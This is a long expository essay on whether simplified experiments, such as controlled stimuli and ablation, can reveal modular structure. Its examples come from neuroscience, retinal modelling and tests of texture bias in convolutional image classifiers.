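# Whether reduced experiments can reveal how a complex system works: controlled stimuli, ablation and claims about modules

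## What a module is, and what a reduced experiment assumes

A reduced experiment simplifies the stimulus, the inputs or the system under study so that fewer things change at once. Neuroscientists run such experiments on brains, and computer scientists run them on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections have been adjusted to a task by training. Both kinds of system have too many interacting parts for anyone to work out what each part does just by watching. So the experimenter shows the system a few carefully built images, cuts one of its inputs or removes a part, and uses the result to argue for a claim about what some part does.

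Damage to Broca's area, a patch of the left frontal lobe, can leave a person struggling to speak, which suggests that the area produces speech. It also plays a role in recognising actions, putting them in sequence and imagining movements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), though researchers once thought it was dedicated to speech. They also thought the fusiform face area served face perception alone, before finding that it responds to cars and birds.

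The damage and the lost speech are both real, but they don't show that the damaged region produces speech. It might instead keep things in order, for both speech and hand movements, or only relay signals to whatever does produce speech. Destroying it would silence the patient in each case.

Cognitive neuroscience relies heavily on this kind of step. In *Modularity and the Possibility of a Cognitive Neuroscience of Central Systems*, Goel and Grafman (1993) describe the standard method as mapping lost behaviours onto brain regions or computations by showing that damage in one place impairs one behaviour and spares another. They add that a search for such dissociations is a search for modules. If they are right, the method depends on what a module is, and the word has at least three meanings.

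### Three senses of "module"

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, brought the word "module" into common use in modern psychology but declined to define it. Instead, he listed nine features and called a system modular when it had them "to some interesting extent". A modular system works fast and automatically, keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness and delivers fairly shallow outputs. It has fixed neural hardware, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic timetable. The other two features need more explanation.

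Domain specificity means that the system handles only a narrow range of tasks, such as analysing faces or the grammar of sentences. Informational encapsulation, which Fodor regarded as more or less essential, means that while the system works on an input it can use only that input and its own internal store, not the rest of what the person knows. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. A viewer can measure the lines, accept that they are equal, and still see one as longer, apparently because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

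A different idea comes from Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, who was writing about complex systems in general and had firms and molecules in mind as much as minds. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has its own temperature. In the usual equation for heat flow (taking the cubicles to be of equal size), the temperature T of cubicle i changes at the rate

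dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ is large if cubicles i and j adjoin within one room, small if a room wall stands between them, and zero if they share no wall. After several hours the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon draws two general propositions from this. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so that one thermometer per room is enough.

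Because of the two time scales, whether the system looks modular depends on when the experimenter takes the reading. If someone runs a heater in one cubicle for a few minutes, then a few hours later the heat has spread through the surrounding room but barely beyond it, and the building looks like a set of separate units. A week later, the reading on every thermometer in the building has changed.

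Separate modifiability is closer to what experimenters do. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To demonstrate this, a researcher needs one manipulation that changes the first part but not the second, and another that does the reverse. In one of his examples, an experiment by Smulders and colleagues, 14 people saw a digit and responded with the left or right hand. The researchers varied how legible the digit was and whether the response took one keystroke or three. They recorded voltages over the motor cortex and split each reaction in two at the moment when the voltages on the two sides began to diverge, which showed that the brain was preparing one hand. Poor legibility lengthened the first interval by 34 milliseconds and the second by only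 1. The longer response added 4 milliseconds to the first interval and 21 to the second.

Half of that result consists of effects that failed to appear, and an absent effect is hard to establish. Sternberg stresses that a non-significant test may mean only that the data were noisy. In another of his examples, with six participants, the effect he treats as negligible measured 2.5 milliseconds, but its 95% confidence interval extended to 15 milliseconds.

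Recent writers often merge the senses. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from strong connections within subsystems and weak ones between them, then adds that modules are typically specialised and largely autonomous. His formal version for machine learning calls a model f modular if it can be rewritten as f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. The formula alone rules out very little, because it doesn't restrict φ and any model fits it if the whole model counts as a single module. The substantive claims are that modules are specialised and autonomous, and these need to be tested by experiment.

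Of the three notions, a reduced experiment can directly test only separate modifiability, because its definition describes the procedure of changing one thing and checking the others. Testing near-decomposability takes more work, because the experimenter has to disturb many parts and measure how far and how fast each disturbance spreads. Experiments can test Fodor's cluster of properties only piecemeal. Removing a part can help show whether the system breaks down selectively, and controlled stimuli can help show whether it is domain-specific and encapsulated, but neither procedure reveals much about whether it is innate. Even a clean lesion study therefore cannot by itself establish that a system is a module in Fodor's sense. A more modest definition suits these experiments better: a module is a component, or a set of components, that does a distinct job and can be changed largely without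 changing how the others do theirs.

### Decomposition and localization

Most of this research follows a strategy that William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), call decomposition and localization. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013) set out its steps in *Evolution and modularity*. Researchers first distinguish the things a system does and pick one to explain. They break that capacity down into simpler operations that would together be enough to produce it. Separately, they divide the system into physical parts. Then they try to match operations to parts. If the match fails, they revise the list of operations, the list of parts, or their idea of what the capacity was.

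Psychologists have proposed that working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind for a short time, includes a "phonological loop", which keeps sounds available by rehearsing them. This is a functional proposal that doesn't yet describe anything in the brain. Localization begins when somebody looks for a brain region whose damage impairs rehearsal and little else. According to Bechtel in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, a model is mechanistic if it identifies components and assigns each a specific task.

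Critics have attacked both the execution and the premise of the strategy. In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, Petri Ylikoski largely accepts the first criticism, agreeing that too many studies that place mental functions in the brain draw hasty conclusions from thin evidence. He rejects the second, that the whole project is misconceived, and defends localization as part of a plausible research heuristic. This seems a fair defence as far as it goes, since a heuristic can still be useful when the first guess is wrong, provided that researchers go back and revise that guess. Silberstein and Chemero go further than Ylikoski would allow, arguing in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013) that systems neuroscience already contains explanations in which both decomposition and localization fail.

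Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen give a small example in which revision would not help much. They re-ran a simulation by Melanie Mitchell in which a robot collects soda cans on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot has no memory and sees only its own square and the four next to it. A table with 243 entries, one for each possible view, determines its next move. An algorithm modelled on natural selection evolved these tables over many generations, and the best eventually scored 480 points, compared with 440 for a program a person wrote.

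Some of the best robots would stand on a can and then walk away, leaving it as a marker. A robot that cannot remember where it has been can clear the neighbouring squares and then come back to the can. An observer can accurately describe this strategy and a second one, in which the robot follows the walls, but neither can be localized because neither has table entries of its own. Changing an entry that matters to the marker strategy also alters how well the wall-following works, so nobody can modify one without affecting the other.

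### Two ways to reduce an experiment, and four assumptions

An experimenter can simplify a system's input or remove parts of the system. Simplifying the input leaves the system intact. For example, a researcher can show an animal bars of light instead of a forest and test what its brain responds to. Removing a part changes the system, so the researcher measures how the remaining parts perform and infers from that what the missing part did. Some experiments do both, as when a surgeon cuts a sensory nerve to take away an input.

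Both methods depend on four assumptions. *Isolation* is the assumption that a manipulation changes only what the experimenter intends. A surgeon who removes a patch of cortex to study it, for example, must not also sever the fibres underneath. *Constancy* is the assumption that the rest of the system keeps working as before. If other regions take over some of the patch's work in the months after surgery, the patient's scores reflect a reorganised brain.

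*Additivity* is the assumption that interactions are negligible, so effects measured one at a time add up. If losing one region lowers a patient's test score by 10 points and losing another also lowers it by 10, losing both should lower it by 20. *Transfer* is the assumption that what holds in the reduced experiment also holds under ordinary conditions. For example, a neuron's response to a bar of light on a blank screen should predict its response to the edge of a table in a furnished room.

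An experiment can fail to isolate a module even when it involves no surgery. Researchers can test whether vision is encapsulated by changing something outside the visual system and checking whether perception changes too. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein had people throw either a heavy or a light ball at a target, and those with the heavy ball judged the target to be farther away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the effect did not appear in a later study that told participants to report only how far away the target looked. The heavy ball had probably changed people's judgement about the target rather than their vision.

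Isolation and constancy are separate requirements, although they often fail together. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen point out that a model gives wrong predictions if an intervention on one variable also shifts other variables that affect the outcome, or if it alters the dependencies among them. The first is a failure of isolation and the second is a failure of constancy. A more precise intervention will not fix a failure of constancy, because the system has changed in response to the intervention.

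Additivity has the advantage that one can check it with a few more measurements. Let M(i, j) be the measured output when one factor is at level i and another at level j. Sternberg writes the condition as

M(2,2) − M(1,1) = [M(2,1) − M(1,1)] + [M(1,2) − M(1,1)].

Changing both factors has the same effect as the two separate changes added together. He cites an experiment by Kounios in which people listened to words while electrodes recorded voltages at the scalp. One factor was whether a word was related in meaning to the word before it, and the other was how often that earlier word had been repeated. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after the word, the factors changed the voltage by 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts, and the interaction between them was 0.01, give or take 0.3, so the effects were very nearly additive. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, however, the two factors interacted substantially.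 A laboratory that had looked only at the later window would have had good evidence for two separate processes and no sign of the earlier interaction.

Fodor thought transfer was the assumption science could least do without. In his view, a successful science needs subsystems that behave much the same when artificially isolated as they do in place. He believed that perception and language met this condition but general reasoning did not, so he expected the study of reasoning to go badly. Biochemists make the same assumption when they study each step of a reaction pathway alone and use the results to explain the whole pathway. The thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines how far that assumption is justified in biochemistry.

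### A worked example

A system with two variables is enough to show how correct experiments can mislead. Let the output be

y = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂.

Suppose an experimenter does not know this rule. They hold x₂ fixed, raise x₁ from 0 to 1 and record how y changes. The result depends on the value of x₂.

| x₂ held at | Rule the experimenter would find | Change in y when x₁ goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
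| 0 | y = x₁ | 1 |
| 1 | y = 3x₁ + 1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | y = −0.5 | 0 |

Every row is correct, the control is perfect, isolation and constancy both hold, and repeating the experiment gives the same number. But somebody who worked only at x₂ = −0.5 would report that x₁ has no effect, and somebody who worked only at x₂ = 1 would report an effect three times as large as the one at x₂ = 0. None of the three experiments gives the rule, because transfer fails: each result holds only at the value of x₂ that produced it.

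In the same system, the effects of ablation, the removal or disabling of a component, are not additive. Removing a variable here means setting it to 0. When both variables are 1, y = 4, and removing either one lowers y to 1, a loss of 3. The two losses add up to 6, but removing both variables lowers y by only 4. When both variables start at 0, setting either one to 1 raises y by 1. These gains add up to 2, but setting both variables to 1 raises y by 4. The additive estimate is therefore too high when starting from the complete system and too low when starting from the empty one.

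None of this means that x₁ and x₂ fail to be modules. One can change either without disturbing the other, which is all that separate modifiability asks. They interact only in their effect on y. A little algebra even makes the interaction disappear, because

1 + 2y = (1 + 2x₁)(1 + 2x₂),

so that the logarithm of 1 + 2y is a plain sum of two terms wherever both brackets are positive. Sternberg makes the general point that when a measurement mixes the contributions of several processes, the researcher has to know, or test, how those contributions combine. An interaction in the data may mean that the parts are entangled. It may also mean that the parts are separate and the measuring scale is the wrong one.

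### The case for reducing anyway

When a system is observed under natural conditions, its variables tend to move together, which can make it impossible to tell what each one does. Suppose that in the wild x₁ and x₂ always take the same value, t. The true rule then gives y = 2t + 2t². But the rule y = 2x₁ + 2x₁², in which x₂ has no effect, fits those observations equally well. Further observation can't distinguish the two rules, because x₁ and x₂ never differ. An experimenter can distinguish them in one trial by setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, where the true rule gives 1 and the false one gives 4. This is the basic argument for control, and it applies to both brains and artificial networks.

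Testing every combination of components would be safer, but the number of combinations quickly becomes impractical. Two components that can each be present or absent give four combinations. Twenty give 1,048,576, while removing the 20 one at a time takes 20 trials and a baseline. Researchers who run the smaller experiment are partly assuming that most of the million combinations would produce nothing unexpected.

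Simon gave a reason to think the bet is often a good one. He imagined two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them as they build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again from loose parts after every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten elements and so loses very little work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first takes roughly 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon argued that evolution should likewise favour systems built from stable subsystems, in which most parts are only weakly connected with most others. The philosopher Peter Carruthers similarly argues that natural selection could not have built anything as complex as the mind unless it could alter the parts one by one. Woodward and Cowie object that many traits cannot be altered separately like this. For example, an animal cannot go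 from two lungs to one without disturbing the developmental machinery that makes its body symmetrical.

Simon also acknowledged that complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might largely escape human observation and understanding, which would make the world look more decomposable than it is. He did not claim to know how much of the appearance comes from the world and how much from the observer. More reduced experiments on poorly understood systems will not settle the question, because nobody can check the answers. To check them, researchers need a system that somebody already understands, such as a microprocessor.

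## Simple stimuli in the study of sensory neurons

Neuroscientists who study the senses mostly simplify the input and leave the system intact. Much of this work concerns vision. Photoreceptors in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, respond to light. After a few stages of processing, retinal ganglion cells send the result to the brain as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A researcher can place an electrode beside one of these cells, show patterns on a screen, and count the spikes that follow.

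Each ganglion cell responds to light in only a small part of the visual field, called its *receptive field*. A full description of the receptive field also gives the effect of light at each point. Many receptive fields have a round centre and a ring-shaped surround where light has the opposite effect. In an ON cell, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surround lowers it. An OFF cell does the reverse. Researchers can map this layout with small spots of light. They can then test how fine a detail the cell responds to by using gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, and narrowing the stripes step by step while keeping the contrast the same.

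Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied these methods to the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Spots had little effect on many of the cells, but a bar or an edge at the right angle made them fire vigorously. If they had used only spots, they might have dismissed many of these cells as unresponsive. The receptive fields of the cells they named "simple" had separate strips where light raised or lowered the firing rate, so a map made with spots roughly predicted which bar would work best. "Complex" cells had no such strips and responded to a bar at the right angle almost anywhere in the receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel also found that cells lying above one another in the cortex tend to respond to the same angle, which encouraged the idea that the cortex consists of repeated modules.

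### White noise and the linear-nonlinear model

To try a bar, an experimenter must already suspect that bars matter. White noise demands less foresight. The screen becomes a checkerboard in which every square flickers at random, independently of the rest. Afterwards the researcher takes the stretch of stimulus that preceded each spike and averages these stretches. The result is the spike-triggered average,

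STA = (1/N) Σₜ yₜ sₜ,

where sₜ is the stimulus over a short window ending at time t, yₜ is the number of spikes at that time, and N is the total number of spikes.

The squares must flicker independently of each other, as an example with two squares shows. Suppose that A and B are each either light (+1) or dark (−1), and that a cell fires whenever A is light. If the squares are independent, the average before a spike is 1 for A and 0 for B, which is the correct map. In a photograph, neighbouring points tend to be alike. If B matches A nine times out of ten, B averages 0.8 before a spike, and the map wrongly shows the cell responding to B. Statisticians can correct for such correlations, but the correction becomes unreliable when two squares hardly ever differ.

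The spike-triggered average usually serves as one half of a *linear-nonlinear model*, which predicts the firing rate r at time t as

r(t) = f(k · s(t)).

The linear part, k, is a filter with one weight for each square at each moment in the window. The model multiplies every brightness by its weight and adds up the products. The nonlinear part, f, turns that sum into a firing rate. It can stay near zero for small sums, as real cells do, and level off for large ones. The spike-triggered average is proportional to k, whatever the exact shape of f, if the cell works like this, f rises steadily, and the brightnesses follow a bell curve (Gaussian noise). Much of the method's appeal is that the researcher can therefore find the filter first and fit f afterwards.

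The average is less useful when a cell responds to both light and dark. A complex cell may fire equally for a white bar and a black bar in the same place, and the two cancel in the average, leaving the map blank even though the cell was firing. The spikes still carry the information, but averaging and an overly simple model fail to recover it. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted a model with two linear-nonlinear stages to 40 minutes of retinal responses to white noise. It predicted ganglion cell spikes 53% better than the one-stage model. Its inner units also matched properties of bipolar cells, the neurons that feed the ganglion cells, although the fit used no bipolar cell recordings.

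### The dispute of 2005

All this work assumes that features found with spots and gratings carry over to natural scenes. *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022), a review by Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch, calls this the underlying assumption of most laboratory studies of the retina. It is the transfer assumption applied to stimuli. In 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two papers that disagreed about how far to trust it.

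Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, described the aim of the field as understanding how neural circuits process the stimuli that animals encounter in their environment. They thought this required knowing both the statistics of natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them. Most of what neuroscientists believed about sensory processing came from simple stimuli that varied along a few chosen dimensions. Felsen and Dan doubted that simple stimuli were enough by themselves and argued that natural stimuli were vital to further progress.

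Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon disagreed in *In Praise of Artifice*. They accepted that a good theory must predict responses to natural scenes, but denied that photographs and films are good probes for developing one. According to *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2019), their main objection was that ordinary natural images have no controlled statistics and no clear interpretation in terms of particular visual mechanisms. If a neuron fires at a picture of a hedge, for example, the cause could be the hedge's edges, texture, depth or brightness gradient, which are all present at once.

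Movshon still defended simple stimuli in 2016, when he spoke at the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. He granted that vision evolved in the natural world, but argued that scientists don't therefore need pictures of that world to study it. Lines, gratings and random dots, he said, had already given a clear account of many visual mechanisms and allowed proper tests of theories. "What more could a reasonable person want?" Johannes Burge, speaking at the same meeting, wanted models that generalise. He said the field was full of models that account very well for performance with artificial stimuli but do poorly on arbitrary natural ones. Jenny Read, who studies depth perception in the praying mantis, needed both realism and artifice. Her stimuli had to look enough like prey to make the insect strike, but some of the most informative were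 images that never occur in nature, in which the contrast seen by one eye is the reverse of that seen by the other.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues give an example that supports Rust and Movshon's view, though it concerns what people see rather than the firing of single neurons. They took a standard model of the visual cortex that had been fitted to people's ratings of how bad the damage looked in a large database of photographs with compression artefacts and other flaws. The model predicted the ratings well but failed to reproduce masking, in which a faint pattern is harder to see on top of a similar pattern than on top of a different one. Faint coarse stripes, for example, should be harder to see against coarse stripes than against fine ones. The database didn't cover such combinations systematically, so a model could fit it without getting them right. Using a few artificial patterns, they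 found the error and a way to correct it, and the corrected model still did well on the photographs.

When variables always change together, their effects are hard to separate, and even millions of photographs may not help if the combinations that would distinguish them are rare. The artificial patterns were good at finding a known kind of error, but they could do little to reveal errors involving phenomena that nobody had yet thought to draw.

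### Fitting on one stimulus, predicting another

Experiments can settle part of the dispute. A researcher records the same neurons while showing white noise and then natural images, and fits one model to each set of responses. The researcher then tests each model on held-out responses to both kinds of stimulus. If the model fitted to noise predicts responses to natural images as well as the model fitted to those images, then white noise was sufficient, at least within the limits of that kind of model. If it does worse, some of what the model captured from noise did not transfer to natural images, or it missed something that matters for them.

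In the mouse retina, how well a model built from responses to white noise predicts responses to photographs depends on the cell. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, mapped receptive fields with white noise and then flashed about 300 photographs for a fifth of a second each. To predict the responses to the photographs, they kept the filter measured with noise and refitted only the output curve. After accounting for the randomness of the responses, they found that the predictions were close to perfect for many cells. For others the predictions were poor, and sometimes there was no visible relation between prediction and response.

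The model's failures were related to how much light and dark varied inside the receptive field. Two photographs with the same filter-weighted total could produce very different numbers of spikes, and the one with more variation usually produced more. Of 898 cells, 651 fired more when this variation was greater, 202 showed no significant effect, and 45 fired less. A patch that is half light and half dark adds up to grey in the linear part of the model, but in many real cells the halves don't cancel, because the bipolar cells feeding a ganglion cell pass on increases more readily than decreases.

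Physiologists had known about this kind of nonlinearity for decades from experiments with gratings whose light and dark stripes swap places. They didn't know whether it mattered outside the laboratory, because brightness varies more smoothly in most natural scenes than in a fine grating. They had found the mechanism with an artificial stimulus, but they needed photographs to learn how many cells it affected in ordinary vision.

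The simple model can perform better when it is fitted to a mixture of stimuli. Bomash, Roudi and Nirenberg (2013), in *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding*, fitted linear-nonlinear models to mouse ganglion cells using both white noise and natural scenes, then tested them on drifting gratings and on scenes not used in the fitting. On average, the model cells carried 91% as much information about which stimulus was shown as the real cells did. The models also predicted that in dim light ON cells would be better than OFF cells at distinguishing slow gratings and worse at distinguishing fast ones, and that this difference would vanish in bright light. Recordings confirmed these predictions. This test is easier to pass than the one Karamanlis and Gollisch used, because a model can get the exact number of spikes wrong and still carry enough information to distinguish one grating from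 another.

The most direct recent test used recordings of 172 ganglion cells from two isolated marmoset retinas (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*). The retinas received white noise, then a natural film with simulated eye movements. The researchers fitted two linear-nonlinear models to each cell, one for the noise and one for the film, using the same number of frames. To test how well each model transferred to the other stimulus, they froze its spatial filter, which describes how the cell weights different places, and refitted the timing and the output curve, so that any loss in performance came from the spatial filter alone.

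The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity when each model was used with its own stimulus, and how much that correlation fell when the spatial map came from the other stimulus.

| Cell type | Cells | Noise, own map | Loss with film map | Film, own map | Loss with noise map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
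| ON parasol | 36 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Midget and parasol cells are standard types in the primate retina. The large OFF group is a mixture with no known counterpart, and the models predicted it worst. Using a map from white noise lowered performance on the film by 0.02 to 0.08. Vystrčilová and colleagues call this loss rather small, and it was smaller than an earlier study by Heitman and colleagues had led them to expect. Using a map from the film on white noise lowered performance more for three of the four types, which counts against the hope that natural stimuli would give the more general model. In two earlier studies of the primary visual cortex, however, models fitted to natural stimuli transferred better to artificial ones than the reverse.

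The small loss on the film may make the noise maps look more accurate than they are, however. Most of the variation in a natural film lies in broad patches of light and shade, which are easy to predict, so a map can be wrong about fine detail and lose little accuracy. The maps did differ between film and noise, with a stronger surround under the film in all four cell types. The receptive field centre was larger under the film in OFF midget cells and about the same size in the other types, although a second method of analysis showed it shrinking in the large OFF cells.

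The *efficient coding* hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons remove redundancy from what they transmit, predicts such changes. Neighbouring points in a natural scene have similar brightness, so subtracting the surround from the centre discards what they share, whereas points in white noise share nothing. The stronger surrounds fit this prediction, but they removed little redundancy when Vystrčilová and colleagues ran the film through the fitted filters. The effect was negligible in three of the four cell types. In ON parasol cells, filters fitted to noise removed 3% of the imbalance between coarse and fine patterns and filters fitted to the film removed 10%, compared with 88% for artificial filters of the same size designed for the purpose.

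### A changed filter in an unchanged system

Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt, meaning that their receptive fields change with the statistics of the stimulus. This is plausible, because ganglion cells adjust to overall brightness and contrast, and some in salamanders and rabbits adjust to correlations in the stimulus. But a difference between two fitted filters is weak evidence of adaptation.

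Consider a system that follows the rule y = x³ and never changes. A researcher who doesn't know the rule feeds it Gaussian input with mean zero and variance s², and fits a straight line y = bx. The slope with the smallest average squared error is

b = E[xy] / E[x²] = E[x⁴] / E[x²] = 3s⁴ / s² = 3s²,

where E stands for the average over inputs. With s = 1 the slope is 3. With s = 2 it is 12. The researcher might report that the system quadruples its sensitivity when the input varies more widely, but the rule was x³ throughout. Wider inputs simply reach the steeper parts of the curve more often.

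The cubic system also fails the cross-prediction test. On the wide inputs, the line fitted to them has a mean squared error of 384, and the line fitted to the narrow inputs has an error of 708. On the narrow inputs, the line fitted to them has an error of 6, and the line fitted to the wide inputs has an error of 87, which is worse than the 15 from always predicting zero. Swapping the lines therefore increases the error on both sets of inputs, by unequal amounts, even though the system cannot adapt.

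This simplest version can't explain the marmoset result, because the researchers refitted the output curve, which would absorb a change of slope, and because correlation ignores scale. A change in the *shape* of the filter needs two inputs. Let c be the brightness at the centre of a made-up cell's receptive field and u the average brightness over its surround, both measured from grey, and let the response be

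y = c − u³.

The surround has almost no effect when u, the average over the surround, is small, and a strong effect when u is large. For Gaussian inputs, the best linear filter gives c a weight of 1 and u a weight of −3 times the variance of u. Suppose the surround covers 100 squares, each with a variance of 1. Under white noise the squares flicker independently and largely cancel, so the variance of u is 0.01 and the fitted weight is only −0.03, which leaves almost no surround in the filter. In a natural film, neighbouring points brighten and darken together. If this raises the variance of u to 0.5, the fitted weight is −1.5, fifty times as large.

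Natural films aren't Gaussian and real cells don't compute cubes, but the example reproduces the finding common to all four marmoset cell types, a surround that is stronger under the film. It also bears on how Vystrčilová and colleagues defend their reading. They considered whether the film might constrain the models less tightly than noise does, and replied that ganglion cells are known to have surrounds, so the white-noise filters should show one if they were more accurate. Because those filters don't, they concluded that the cell must not engage its surround under noise. That may well be right, but the made-up cell doesn't engage its surround under noise either, even though it never adapts.

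If the neuron adapts, the assumption of constancy fails because the component differs between the two experiments, and each filter may describe it correctly in one state. If the neuron is fixed but nonlinear, constancy holds and only transfer fails, because a linear filter is a poor summary of a curved rule and each stimulus samples a different part of the curve. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could interrupt both the noise and the film with the same brief test pattern, one that outlasts the cell's immediate memory of what came before. A fixed cell must then respond in the same way after either one. Vystrčilová and colleagues acknowledge that a shared probe would have been ideal and that their recordings didn't include one. The same question is unresolved in older work on cats, in which Lesica and colleagues found larger centres and stronger surrounds under natural films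 in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the next stage after the retina.

### From natural films back to bars

A more flexible model should suffer less from this problem. Fitting y = ax + bx³ to the cubic system gives a = 0 and b = 1 whatever the variance of the input. If the problem lies in the model, a model flexible enough to capture a neuron's nonlinearities should generalize from one kind of stimulus to another.

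*The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (Qiu, Schmors and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from the endings of ganglion cell axons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps mice escape predators and catch prey. Three awake mice watched natural films and two standard artificial probes: a "chirp", in which the whole screen flickers with changing speed and contrast, and a bright bar moving in eight directions. The researchers then trained a deep neural network on the responses to the films alone, with pupil size and running speed as extra inputs. On films held back from training, the median correlation between the network's predictions and the average recorded response was 0.761.

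The network was trained without chirps or bars, but it accurately predicted the responses to both in all three mice. The direction of movement that produced the strongest predicted response also closely matched the recordings. The result applies only to endings that responded reliably, since the researchers trained on 17,272 of the 63,747 available. It is still good evidence that the network learned more than the regularities of natural scenes, because the chirps and bars look nothing like the training films.

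The comparison with the marmoset is imperfect because the species differ and one retina was in a dish while the other was in a living animal. Qiu and colleagues also transferred a whole model in one direction, whereas the marmoset study transferred a spatial map in both. But the two results are compatible, since a linear filter can change with the stimulus even when a richer description of the same cells does not.

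Models of the visual cortex show a similar pattern. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained a network on the responses of mouse visual cortex to natural videos, and it then predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns. In both cases, researchers used natural stimuli to build the model and artificial ones to test it, so Felsen and Dan could cite the results in defense of natural stimuli, and Rust and Movshon could fairly cite them in defense of artificial ones.

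A model can predict a system's responses well without identifying the system's parts. The philosopher Chirimuuta, writing about models of the primary visual cortex, notes that researchers may know every connection in an artificial network and still find it hard to explain how the network reaches its answers. One retinal model partly addresses this problem. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues found that a three-layer network predicted responses to natural scenes almost as accurately as the variability of the recordings allows. In a preprint of the same work, *The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes* (2019), they reported that units inside the network were highly correlated with interneurons, the cells between photoreceptors and ganglion cells. They had recorded those interneurons separately and had not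 used the recordings to fit the model.

Such models can also account for effects that physiologists first found with artificial stimuli. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (Höfling, Szatko and colleagues, 2024) reports that taking apart a network model of the retina has suggested how some surprisingly complex responses arise from simpler steps. These include the burst of spikes when a moving object reverses and the response to a missing flash in a regular series. This is better evidence about components than a high score alone. But it is still a correlation, and a unit whose activity resembles an interneuron's need not have the same function in the circuit.

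Qiu and colleagues sorted the axon endings by their responses to chirps and bars, which first gave 82 clusters. They removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 61, and merged these into 50 for display. They call the 50 groups "response types" rather than cell types because they had no independent evidence from anatomy or genes, and they say that 50 is not an estimate of the true number of types. The groups seem to reflect more than the choice of stimuli. Most occupied a limited range of depths in the colliculus, though depth was not used in the sorting. A simple classifier could also usually recover an ending's type from the numbers that the film-trained network had learned for it, with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 where chance was 0.05.

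Controlled stimuli, checked against natural ones, can support the claim that the retina sends the brain many distinct kinds of signal. It is harder to tell whether each kind has its own job. When Qiu and colleagues gave their network simulated images of an approaching object, a few response types peaked when the object filled a fixed angle of between about 10 and 15 degrees, as a collision detector should. They present this as a hypothesis because they have not yet recorded from a mouse viewing those images. Even if recordings matched the simulation, they would show only that these cells signal an approaching object. To show that a mouse uses the signal to escape, researchers would have to silence those cells and see whether the mouse still runs.

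## Controlled images in tests of artificial vision networks

Experimenters can also show controlled images to artificial networks, which don't tire and normally give the same answer to the same image. Since 2018 they have used such images to debate the claim that networks which classify photographs rely on texture, such as a cat's fur, whereas people rely on shape, such as the cat's outline.

Most of the networks in these tests are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters over an image, feeds the results through further layers of filters, and outputs a score for each category. Many were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. According to the usual account, early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and later layers combine the parts into objects such as cars.

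Some findings conflicted with the view that CNNs rely on an object's overall shape. CNNs could still classify images in which that shape had been scrambled, but did badly on sketches. A variant that could combine evidence only within patches 33 pixels wide still placed the correct category among its top five guesses for 86% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the unrestricted version.

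### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these images, but they had not been trained on silhouettes and might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs, in which shape matched one category and texture matched another.

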